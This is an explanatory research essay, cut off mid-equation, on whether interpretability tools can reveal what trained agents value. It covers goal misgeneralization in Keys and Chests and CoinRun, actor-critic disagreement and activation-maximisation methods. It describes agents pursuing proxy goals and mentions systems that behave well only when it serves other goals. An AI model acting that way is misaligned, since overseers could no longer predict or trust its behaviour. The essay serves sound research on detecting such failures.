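# Whether interpretability can reveal what a trained agent values

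## What it means to read an agent's values from its network

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the network scores well on some task. The procedure rewards the score however the network achieves it, so a network that plays a game well may be aiming to win or aiming at something that usually accompanied winning. Some researchers therefore look inside networks for signs of what they are aiming at, which the field often loosely calls their values. They have tried this on video-game agents, on the networks that grade chatbots' answers during training, and on chatbots themselves.

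The word "values" covers several different things here, and evidence about one of them is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

### A small agent and its parts

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a maze game called Keys and Chests. When the agent reaches a key, the key appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears.

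The *reward* is a number that the game returns after each step. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns a positive reward and keys earn nothing. The *policy*, or actor, is the part of the agent that chooses actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines it as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The *value function*, or critic, estimates the total future reward from the current situation, counting later rewards less than earlier ones. *Activations* are the numbers that the network's units produce as it computes these outputs from the screen image. They change with every frame, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends.

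Training connects the reward, the critic and the policy. As the agent plays, the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. The training procedure makes the agent's actions more probable if they lead to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable if they lead to less. It also uses the difference to correct the critic. After training, the reward no longer affects how the agent plays. In agents of this type, the critic doesn't either, because the policy picks the moves. An engineer could delete the critic's output and the agent would make the same moves.

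### Four things "what it values" can mean

The most obvious candidate for the agent's values is the *training reward*, here the opening of chests. This is part of the training set-up, so we can identify it without looking inside the network. People disagree about whether it also describes the trained agent. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes the computations inside a network without becoming the thing the network pursues. The writer Gwern, in a reply cited in the discussion thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms.

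The *predicted reward* is the critic's output, a forecast that depends on both what the agent will do and what the game rewards.

The *behavioural goal* is the goal that best describes what the agent does, including in situations it never met in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that almost anything has a goal in this sense. A bottle cap, for example, acts as if its goal were to behave like a bottle cap. Describing a system by its goal is useful only if that description is simpler than a list of what the system does.

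The last is the *internal goal*, a representation inside the network that the agent uses to choose. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that control behaviour and, unlike habits, combine flexibly with knowledge about the world. Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by changing what an action leads to, for example by moving the water in a maze and watching whether the rat still runs to the old place. It is much less clear what a goal representation would look like in a network. In an AXRP interview, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI, suggested one possibility, that the network gives each possible future a number and acts on the highest, though he was not sure he believed it. His interviewer added that a number attached to each action need not concern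 the long term, since an agent could score actions by whether they involve waving its left arm.

The Keys and Chests experiment shows how the goal an agent learns can differ from the one it was trained on. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, and it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were of no use.

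Suppose one chest remains in such a level, the agent holds one key, and three more keys lie about the maze. The training reward gives those three keys no value. An accurate forecast of future reward would give them slightly negative value, because this agent will make a detour to fetch them and reach the chest later. A critic that had seen only the training levels would probably give them positive value, since every extra key there meant an extra chest. The agent's behavioural goal is roughly "collect keys". Keys are a *proxy goal*, something that went along with reward in training and that the agent pursues in its place.

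The experiment gives only a clue about the agent's internal goal. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory display. Whatever drives its movement may respond to a key-shaped patch anywhere on the screen, but that is a guess based only on its behavior.

The reward an agent receives in training can differ greatly from the reward its network predicts, which matters when searching for high-value inputs, the inputs to which a network gives unusually high scores. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe. The researchers held a scene fixed and edited only the inventory. Adding wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone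 pickaxe generally lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. When they swapped inventories between early and late scenes, the late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes for 89.1% of the pairs. This is because an agent with a full inventory has already collected most of the available reward. Someone who searched for the inputs this critic scores highest would find an empty-handed agent at the start of the game, and might conclude that the agent dislikes tools, even though training rewarded it for making them.

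There is also some evidence that the critic and policy rely on different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the two extract different kinds of information when each has its own network. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) finds that representations good for estimating value were not the best for predicting actions, even where the value estimates were reliable. Langosco and colleagues saw this difference in one agent, the one that runs past the coin it was trained to collect.

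### Why not just watch what it does

In Keys and Chests, watching the agent was enough to tell which goal it had learned. Levels with many keys separated "open chests" from "collect keys", and the agent's behavior clearly showed which one it pursued. But the experimenters first had to think of levels that would separate the two goals.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a toy case in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so watching the agent in those mazes can't show which goal it has. The two goals diverge once the agent meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this in a lemma. Suppose two goals make the same policies optimal throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere,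 and the training procedure doesn't favor some agents that do well in training over others. Then training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, though the lemma doesn't establish how likely this is.

Even knowing an agent's goal would not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. Doctors then want to use it on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. The paper constructs two models of the disease that fit everything observed so far but imply opposite treatments for the new patients. An observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose. In other cases the observations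 do rule out some decisions, so behaviour narrows the possibilities but does not always leave only one. This result is related to the older proof that behaviour does not uniquely determine a reward.

Two further problems are more practical. First, some situations are too dangerous to stage. Nobody can safely test whether a system would turn down a real chance to do catastrophic harm. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) considers this the most fundamental difficulty in controlling an AI's motives. Second, good or bad conduct can have more than one cause. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that a failure may show lack of ability rather than lack of a goal, and that a system with other goals may behave well whenever doing so serves those goals.

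Their own experiment loosely resembles Keys and Chests. A language model had to move through a grid to a goal square, past a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The key therefore attracts the model somewhat, but these counts can't show whether the model has anything like a goal of getting keys or has merely read enough text in which keys turn out to matter.

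An agent's network may not contain a goal to find, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that it does. A mouse that reliably finds cheese may be tracking only something yellow, in which case the cheese is part of our description and not of the mouse's internal state. There is also no natural level of detail for describing the goal, which could be any cheese, this cheese, or this cheese now. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. That experiment seems to me weaker than their argument, since reading the weights of many separately trained networks is different from reading the activations of one network as it runs. The problem of choosing a level of detail is harder to dismiss, because "keys", "key-shaped patches"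 and "things of that colour" could all describe the same internal state of the Keys and Chests agent.

### Ways of looking inside

A *readout* here is any score, image or description that researchers take from inside a network as evidence of what the network values. Five methods produce or check most readouts.

*Attribution* divides a network's output among the parts of the input, or the internal features, that contributed to it. For example, it might show that most of the critic's estimate for a frame of Keys and Chests comes from the pixels of one chest.

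*Activation maximisation* searches for the input that maximises a chosen unit or output of a network. Applied to a critic, it yields the screen with the highest predicted reward, which may be one the game could never show.

*Feature inversion* starts from the network's internal activations and reconstructs an input, or a description of one, that would produce them. If a detail is missing from the reconstruction, the network has probably discarded it by that point.

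A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a quantity such as the number of keys in the inventory. If the probe predicts accurately on new data, the activations carry that information in a simple form, though the network may not use it.

*Steering* means adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. The vector is a list of numbers, one per activation, and may come from a probe or from the difference between the activations in two kinds of situation.

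### Three tests for a readout

The same three tests apply to each case below. A readout passes the *prediction test* if it predicts the system's choices in situations unlike those researchers used to fit it. It passes the *intervention test* if changing the readout, or the activations behind it, changes the choices. It passes the *explanation test* if it explains why the system values what it values.

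A readout can look excellent and still do badly on prediction and intervention. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran three language models as agents in small grid mazes and a simulated web shop. In the mazes, they fitted a linear probe to the distance from the goal after each possible move, given what the agent had seen so far. They tested the probe on held-out decisions in mazes of the same kind. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe picked out the best move about 98% of the time, while the model made the best move about 41% of the time. The probe's choice matched the model's actual move in at most 40% of cases.

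Steering gave a similar result. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction, at the strength the probe implied, changed the model's preferences very little. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different vector, learned from how activations shift when a maze cell changes from free to blocked. Using the probe to choose the move and this vector to steer, they raised the number of test mazes the small model solved from 14 to 30 out of 100. The network already held the information but mostly did not act on it. Calling the probed quantity "what the agent values" would therefore have been a mistake, which only the comparison with the agent's choices reveals.

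The explanation test is the hardest to pass, because a readout can pass all the others without passing this one. Suppose a probe on the Keys and Chests agent responds to keys and predicts the agent's path in new mazes, and steering against the probe changes where the agent goes. The agent might still be pursuing keys as a means to chests, keys for their own sake, or a shape that keys happen to have. To tell which, someone would need to understand what produces the probe's score, and what in training led to it, well enough to predict what the agent will do once keys no longer open anything.

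## The CoinRun agent: what its value estimate responds to and where it goes

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, gets past moving enemies, buzzsaws and pits of lava, and collects a coin at the right end. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. In 2020 Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, and several colleagues trained an agent on this game, worked out which objects raised or lowered its critic's estimate of future reward, and found that coins raised it. A year later the team behind the Keys and Chests experiment moved the coin, and the agent ran past it.

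Hilton's agent saw one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and had no memory. Two shaded squares in the top left corner showed how fast it was moving. The image passed through five convolutional layers, which look for the same patterns at every position, and then through three fully connected layers. The last layer had one unit for the value estimate and one for each of the nine possible actions, so the critic and the actor shared every layer except the last. Because the coin is the only reward in the game, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for the time it will take.

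### Dividing the value estimate among objects

Hilton and colleagues began with the third of the agent's five convolutional layers. Its units responded to recognisable objects, while the other layers were much harder to interpret. The layer outputs a grid with 32 channels at each position, and each channel detects one pattern across the whole grid.

The image x produces activations A(x) at this layer, and the rest of the network, F, computes the value estimate from them, so V(x) = F(A(x)). The task is to divide this estimate among the activations.

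The simplest way to assign credit is to multiply each activation by the slope of F, the rate at which the value changes as that activation rises. This can go badly wrong. Suppose the value rises by 4 points as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the activation is 2 in the current image. The slope at 2 is zero, so this method gives the activation no credit, although it contributed all 4 points.

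Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the way up from zero:

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the layer's activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. ∇F is the list of slopes at each stage, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. In the example, the slope is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 2. Multiplying that by the activation of 2 gives the right answer, 4. In practice, the team took the slopes at ten stages. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the value estimate for this image minus the estimate the network would give if the whole layer were at zero.

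The result is one number for every channel at every position, which is too many to read. To group them, the team computed attributions for a few thousand frames of play and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as weighted sums of a few patterns. The technique can't handle negative numbers, so they first separated the positive attributions from the negative ones. Each pattern was close to a single channel, so the grouping mostly picked out the channels that mattered most to the value estimate.

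The researchers then looked at the patches of game images that activated each pattern most and named the pattern by hand, using names such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". They had also tried to generate such images from scratch, but on this network that produced only clouds of colour. The finished tool coloured each frame of a game to show which objects raised or lowered the value estimate.

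### Coins, buzzsaws and edits to the network

Coins usually raised the value estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. But in one frame, the buzzsaw feature raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the position next to it. The researchers thought this happened because some things in the game tend to appear together.

The tool was good at explaining sudden errors. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature had responded to the agent's crouching figure. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

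To check whether the features affected the agent's behavior, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the edited agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures did not increase. After a similar edit to the feature for left-moving enemies, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

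The buzzsaw feature therefore passes the intervention test. The actor and the critic share the edited layer, so the rise in collisions shows that the policy uses the feature too. Attribution to the value estimate alone could not have shown this. But the feature is only part of how the agent avoids buzzsaws. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting them. The edit caused only about 40% as many failures, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% at most before it began to damage the agent's other abilities.

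### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could read these features only because the training levels were so varied. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network usually develops readable features for one kind of thing, such as whole objects, if and only if that kind of thing varied enough during training. A network trained on a few levels can memorise them without learning a general detector for objects such as buzzsaws. Variety may not be enough, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

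To test this, they trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature did well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table averages the results across both agents and both judges.

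| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The agents that performed well on new levels also had features that people could understand. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

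The ratings are rough, as the wide ranges show. Hilton and colleagues pointed out that the judges could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

CoinRun's levels vary in where the platforms and obstacles are, but in the ordinary game the coin is always at the right end. If the hypothesis is correct, nothing in training pushed the network to represent the coin separately from the end of the level.

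### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that describes the Keys and Chests agent, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained their own agent on 100,000 ordinary levels. They then separated the coin from the end of the level by testing the agent on levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident on the way.

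A second team built its own version of the game with a movable coin. The team's project page, *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows an agent doing the same thing in videos that the team says it cherry-picked.

The agent can hit the coin by accident, so its score is a misleading measure of its interest in coins. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random, without any input from the screen, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could easily come from being better at staying alive. The researchers also found the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

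Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin at a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. As this share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often at test time. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same experiments (jbkjr is Jack Koch's username). A reader there noted from the post's chart that moving the coin in just 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, and wondered whether they had learned that running right was not enough before they were skilled enough to do anything else.

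### Where the critic and the actor disagree

An agent that runs past the coin could still have a critic that gives coins a high value. Koch and colleagues checked this by comparing the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

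The researchers also made attribution maps, using the slope of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps were hard to read because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, so the researchers looked only at the size of each effect, not its direction. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

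Koch and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin normally is, so an agent that wanted what its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. They concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had simply learned to move right.

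The actor may keep going simply because training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin, so it never had to learn what to do at the end of a level. The critic's estimates beyond the wall are also guesses, since its training included no such scenes. Still, the actor's behaviour clearly did not match the critic's estimates, even though the two shared the convolutional part of the network, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

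*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* suggests why this can happen. Its example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent can act well using only the quality of the current part, but forecasting its total reward also requires the number of parts still to come. The paper measured a similar difference in agents trained on Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun. Giving the actor and critic separate networks reduced the actor network's information about which training level the agent was in by 20% and raised the critic network's by 35%. In CoinRun, likewise, a forecast depends heavily on how close the end is, while choosing the next jump depends mostly on what is nearby.

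### Hilton's tools on the altered game

jbkjr and Langosco also tried Hilton's attribution tools on the game with the moved coin. On ordinary levels the tools had shown the coin raising the value estimate. On the altered levels it generally no longer did. When they repeated the grouping of channels, the single coin feature disappeared. Coins now turned up in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, and suggested that the network's way of detecting coins depends on what surrounds them.

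They also ran the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, whose critic had appeared to assign value to coins. Like their own agent, it ignored the moved coin and ran past it.

In the comments, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the way they had used his tools. His network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the altered game came from the Procgen version, which lacks the squares showing the agent's speed. The test therefore changed more than the coin's position. This could matter especially for the coin feature, because Hilton's study had found that the feature also responded strongly to a white speed square.

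Hilton also pointed out that they had used the altered game both to pick the most important features and to measure each feature's effect on the value estimate. The coin feature might still have affected the estimate there, but too weakly to be picked. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their effect on the altered ones.

If the coin feature did have less effect in the altered game, the lower part of the network might have responded less to a coin in an unusual place, or the upper part might have given the same response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of the two. He also warned about naming features after the images that activate them most. One of his own features had buzzsaws in all its top examples but often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

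All of this makes the comparison between the two sets of attributions weak evidence about how the network detects coins, but it doesn't change the fact that the agent's behaviour had already ruled out the idea that it was after the coin.

### Which readouts could have told the coin from the wall?

Hilton and colleagues used an example to explain why some of their attributions had unexpected signs. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and the coin and the end wall always come into view together. A network could add 1 point for each object, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for one object and nothing for the other.

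| How the network divides the 2 points | Coin and wall in view | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the coin | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| All to the wall | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Half to each | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 to the coin, −1 to the wall | +2 | +3 | −1 |

Ordinary levels contain only the situation in the first column, where all four networks give the same answer. Checking the accuracy of the value estimate on those levels would not distinguish the networks. Collecting the frames with the highest estimates would not help either, since they would all show both a coin and a wall. A linear probe trained on such frames to detect coins could just as well be detecting walls.

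Attribution can do better, because it splits the value estimate among positions in the image. The 2 points would fall on the coin in the first network and on the wall in the second. But this works only if the feature at the coin's position responds to the coin alone. Judging by the layer sizes, each unit in the layer Hilton studied covers a patch of the image about 24 pixels wide, which is enough to include a coin and part of the wall beside it. A channel that detects "coin beside a wall" would have coins in its top examples, so people would naturally name it "coin".

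Such a channel would fit what Hilton's network did. It would raise the value estimate on ordinary levels and respond less to a coin in the open, and it might well respond to a yellow-brown shape beside a wall. Neither team tested this explanation. The explanation does not fit the agent that Koch and colleagues trained, whose value estimate was no higher with a coin in view, even at the end of the level.

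A larger problem is that attribution of the value estimate reveals little about the policy. Hilton's tool could also attribute the policy's outputs, but that might have missed a habit of running right. Attribution divides up only the change in output that the layer's activations make, compared with setting them all to zero. If the network would favour "right" even with the activations at zero, attribution would not assign that preference to any object on the screen.

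Removing the coin feature from the network would have been more informative. Hilton and colleagues removed the features for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies but did not report doing the same for the coin. If the agent had then hesitated or missed coins near the end of the level, that would have been good evidence that the coin affected where it went. If it had played on as before, the result would have been harder to interpret, since the network might have had another way to detect coins, as it did with buzzsaws.

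Changing the scene gave the clearest answers, since it supplies the missing columns of the table. The 950 images did this for the critic, and the moved coin for the actor. As in Keys and Chests, someone first had to suspect that the two goals might differ.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate part of this step. Their algorithm, which belongs to the company Aligned AI, collected frames from 50 altered levels with no information about reward, then produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the original training levels. One amounted to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose the intended function by looking at a high-scoring image for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% before. The images were useful because the two functions disagreed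 about the altered levels, so the algorithm still needed frames from levels where the coin and the end were apart.

### Later work on which goal an agent learns

More recent studies have mostly moved from CoinRun to simpler environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses "distinguishing" levels, in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behavior, and scores agents on both. The two scores together help distinguish an agent that competently pursues the proxy from one that does neither competently, which a low score on the intended goal alone can't do.

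*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a policy made of explicit if-then tests. In its example, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, without any specially designed test levels. A new tree trained on randomised levels solved them. Reading a tree has an advantage over attribution because the tree is the whole policy, but it works only when the policy is small enough for a person to read.

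In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. To test the agents, they had each one choose between two objects, running all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times each. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

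For each agent, they gave every object a score, s, chosen to best predict the agent's choices. Such scores are called *fitted utilities*. The probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), so a bigger gap in scores means a more reliable choice. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require such consistent preferences, since each agent had only ever had one goal at a time.

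Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. The two results are compatible because the networks and objects differed, and together they show that neither feature always has more influence.

The order of the two training stages could also change what an agent ended up preferring, because what it learned to value in the first stage tended to persist after the second, even if the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

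Brown and Young built a model of this process that tracks a few numbers through training and predicts the agent's later choices from its training history alone. It predicted them well, even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. For these small maze agents, a record of the training can help researchers guess which proxies to test for before they look inside the network.

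## Atari and driving agents: generating the situations a network rates highest

The Keys and Chests and CoinRun experiments worked because researchers suspected a particular confusion and built levels to expose it. Researchers can instead search for the screens where a network's value estimate is highest or lowest. If those screens show something unexpected, they have found a problem without having to guess it first. The search methods come from work on image classifiers, networks that label photographs, and have proved much harder to use on agents.

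### Building an input from scratch

Hilton and colleagues named their CoinRun features after the game images that activated them most. But it is often unclear which part of a real image activates a feature. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The unit may or may not be responding to the grass.

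Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, avoided this by constructing the image, and they named the technique activation maximisation. Let h(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for the input image x. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes:

x* = argmax h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

Argmax means the x that makes h(x) largest. ‖x‖, the overall size of the pixel values, has to stay at a fixed level ρ because otherwise the search could often raise h just by making the pixels more extreme.

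The search starts from random pixels. It computes the slope of h with respect to each pixel, then moves all the pixels a small step uphill:

x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

Here η is the step size. After each step the program rescales the image to size ρ, and it stops when h has almost stopped rising. This finds a peak, though not necessarily the highest one. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

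To find a high-value input for an agent, a researcher replaces h with the critic's value estimate, V. But most possible images look nothing like the game. Suppose a CoinRun critic adds 0.01 to its estimate for every yellow pixel, because only coins were yellow in training. A real screen with a 20-pixel coin gains 0.2. An entirely yellow screen of 64 by 64 pixels gains 40.96, so the search would move toward an image like that. The result would accurately show what raises the critic's estimate, but few people would associate it with coins.

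One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unrealistic images:

x* = argmax [h(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) measures how unrealistic the image is, and λ sets how much that counts. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. It would not help with the yellow screen, where neighbouring pixels don't differ. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses an objective of this form on image classifiers, and keeps its images natural by fixing how much coarse and fine detail they contain.

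Nguyen and colleagues used a stronger remedy. They took a generator, G, a network that turns a list of numbers y into a realistic picture, and searched over the lists instead of the pixels:

y* = argmax [h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The slopes pass back through the classifier, then the generator, and only y changes, so the search can now reach only pictures that G can produce. Researchers have since run similar searches on chat models, looking for images that the models prefer.

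### Recovering what a layer keeps

Feature inversion starts from a real image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the activations A(x₀) that an image x₀ produced at one layer of a classifier. They then searched for an image that would produce the same activations:

x* = argmin [‖A(x) − A(x₀)‖² / ‖A(x₀)‖² + λR(x)]

Argmin means the x that makes the expression smallest. The first term measures how far the candidate's activations are from the original's, and the second again penalizes unrealistic images. The search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to make the expression smaller. Repeating the search gives several reconstructions that produce nearly the same activations in that layer, so whatever varies among them is information that the layer has mostly lost.

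Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct images from a classifier's activations in one step. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the classifier's label probabilities. But a trained decoder also learns what pictures usually look like, so it could colour grass green whether or not the classifier kept that information. For language models, some newer methods describe the activations in text instead of producing an image.

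F, the part of an agent's network above the chosen layer, computes the value estimate from that layer's activations alone, so two screens with identical activations must receive the same value. If reconstructions that exactly matched a CoinRun screen's activations always kept the end wall but sometimes left out the coin, the critic could not be responding to the coin. Finding the coin in every reconstruction would prove much less, because F might not use it and the layer might keep it only because the actor uses it. In practice, the activations never match exactly, and F could be very sensitive to the small remaining difference.

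Inversion therefore shows which distinctions reach the layer that computes value, but not whether they raise or lower the value estimate. Activation maximisation shows what raises the estimate, though only in extreme situations that the agent may never encounter. Neither method tests whether the policy uses the same information.

It also matters what a reconstruction is made from. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds its input, on the screens each of five agents had encountered. It took sharp reconstructions as a sign that an agent had strong internal representations. But the autoencoders never received the agents' activations, so a blurry reconstruction might only mean that an agent had visited screens that were hard to compress. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) makes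 its reconstructions from the learned representation itself. It uses a triangle that moves and turns on a plane to illustrate how the representation depends on which of those movements the agent controls.

### Direct search on game agents

In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) tried activation maximisation on agents that play Atari games, including Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. Some of these agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which have no separate actor. A DQN estimates the future reward that would follow each possible action (its Q-value) and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its value estimates therefore determine its moves, unlike those of the CoinRun critic.

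Images optimised to raise or lower a DQN's Q-values in Seaquest were not readable. Images optimised for Rainbow, a more advanced version of DQN, were more readable. Rainbow estimates the probability of each level of future reward, and the image optimised for its first output, roughly the probability of a low reward, seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed. The researchers suggested using a generative model of Atari frames to restrict the search.

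Direct optimisation produced only "featureless clouds of color" beyond the first layer of Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun network. The team tried shifting the image slightly between steps, penalising extreme colours and changing the objective. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork. None of these changes noticeably affected the quality of the images.

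Their explanation was that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. An agent can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels because little else in the game looks similar. Such shortcuts work on game screens, which is why real frames gave readable features. But training never determined how the shortcuts should respond to other kinds of images, which make up most of what the search passes through. The failure of the randomly generated artwork is some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, in which more visual variety would be enough. Hilton and colleagues suggested that variety may have to be judged by what the task requires of the network.

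### A generator for game screens

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also got poor images from direct search, even with blurring, jitter and smoothness penalties. They attributed this to features that were too simple to reconstruct a screen from, so they trained a generator for each game and searched within it.

They first let the agent play, with a one-in-ten chance of a random move at each step, and collected 10,000 frames. They then trained an encoder that compresses each frame into a distribution over 100 numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the frame from them. For a frame s and its rebuilt version ŝ, training minimised three terms:

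loss = weighted pixel error + η‖Q(s) − Q(ŝ)‖² + λ·KL

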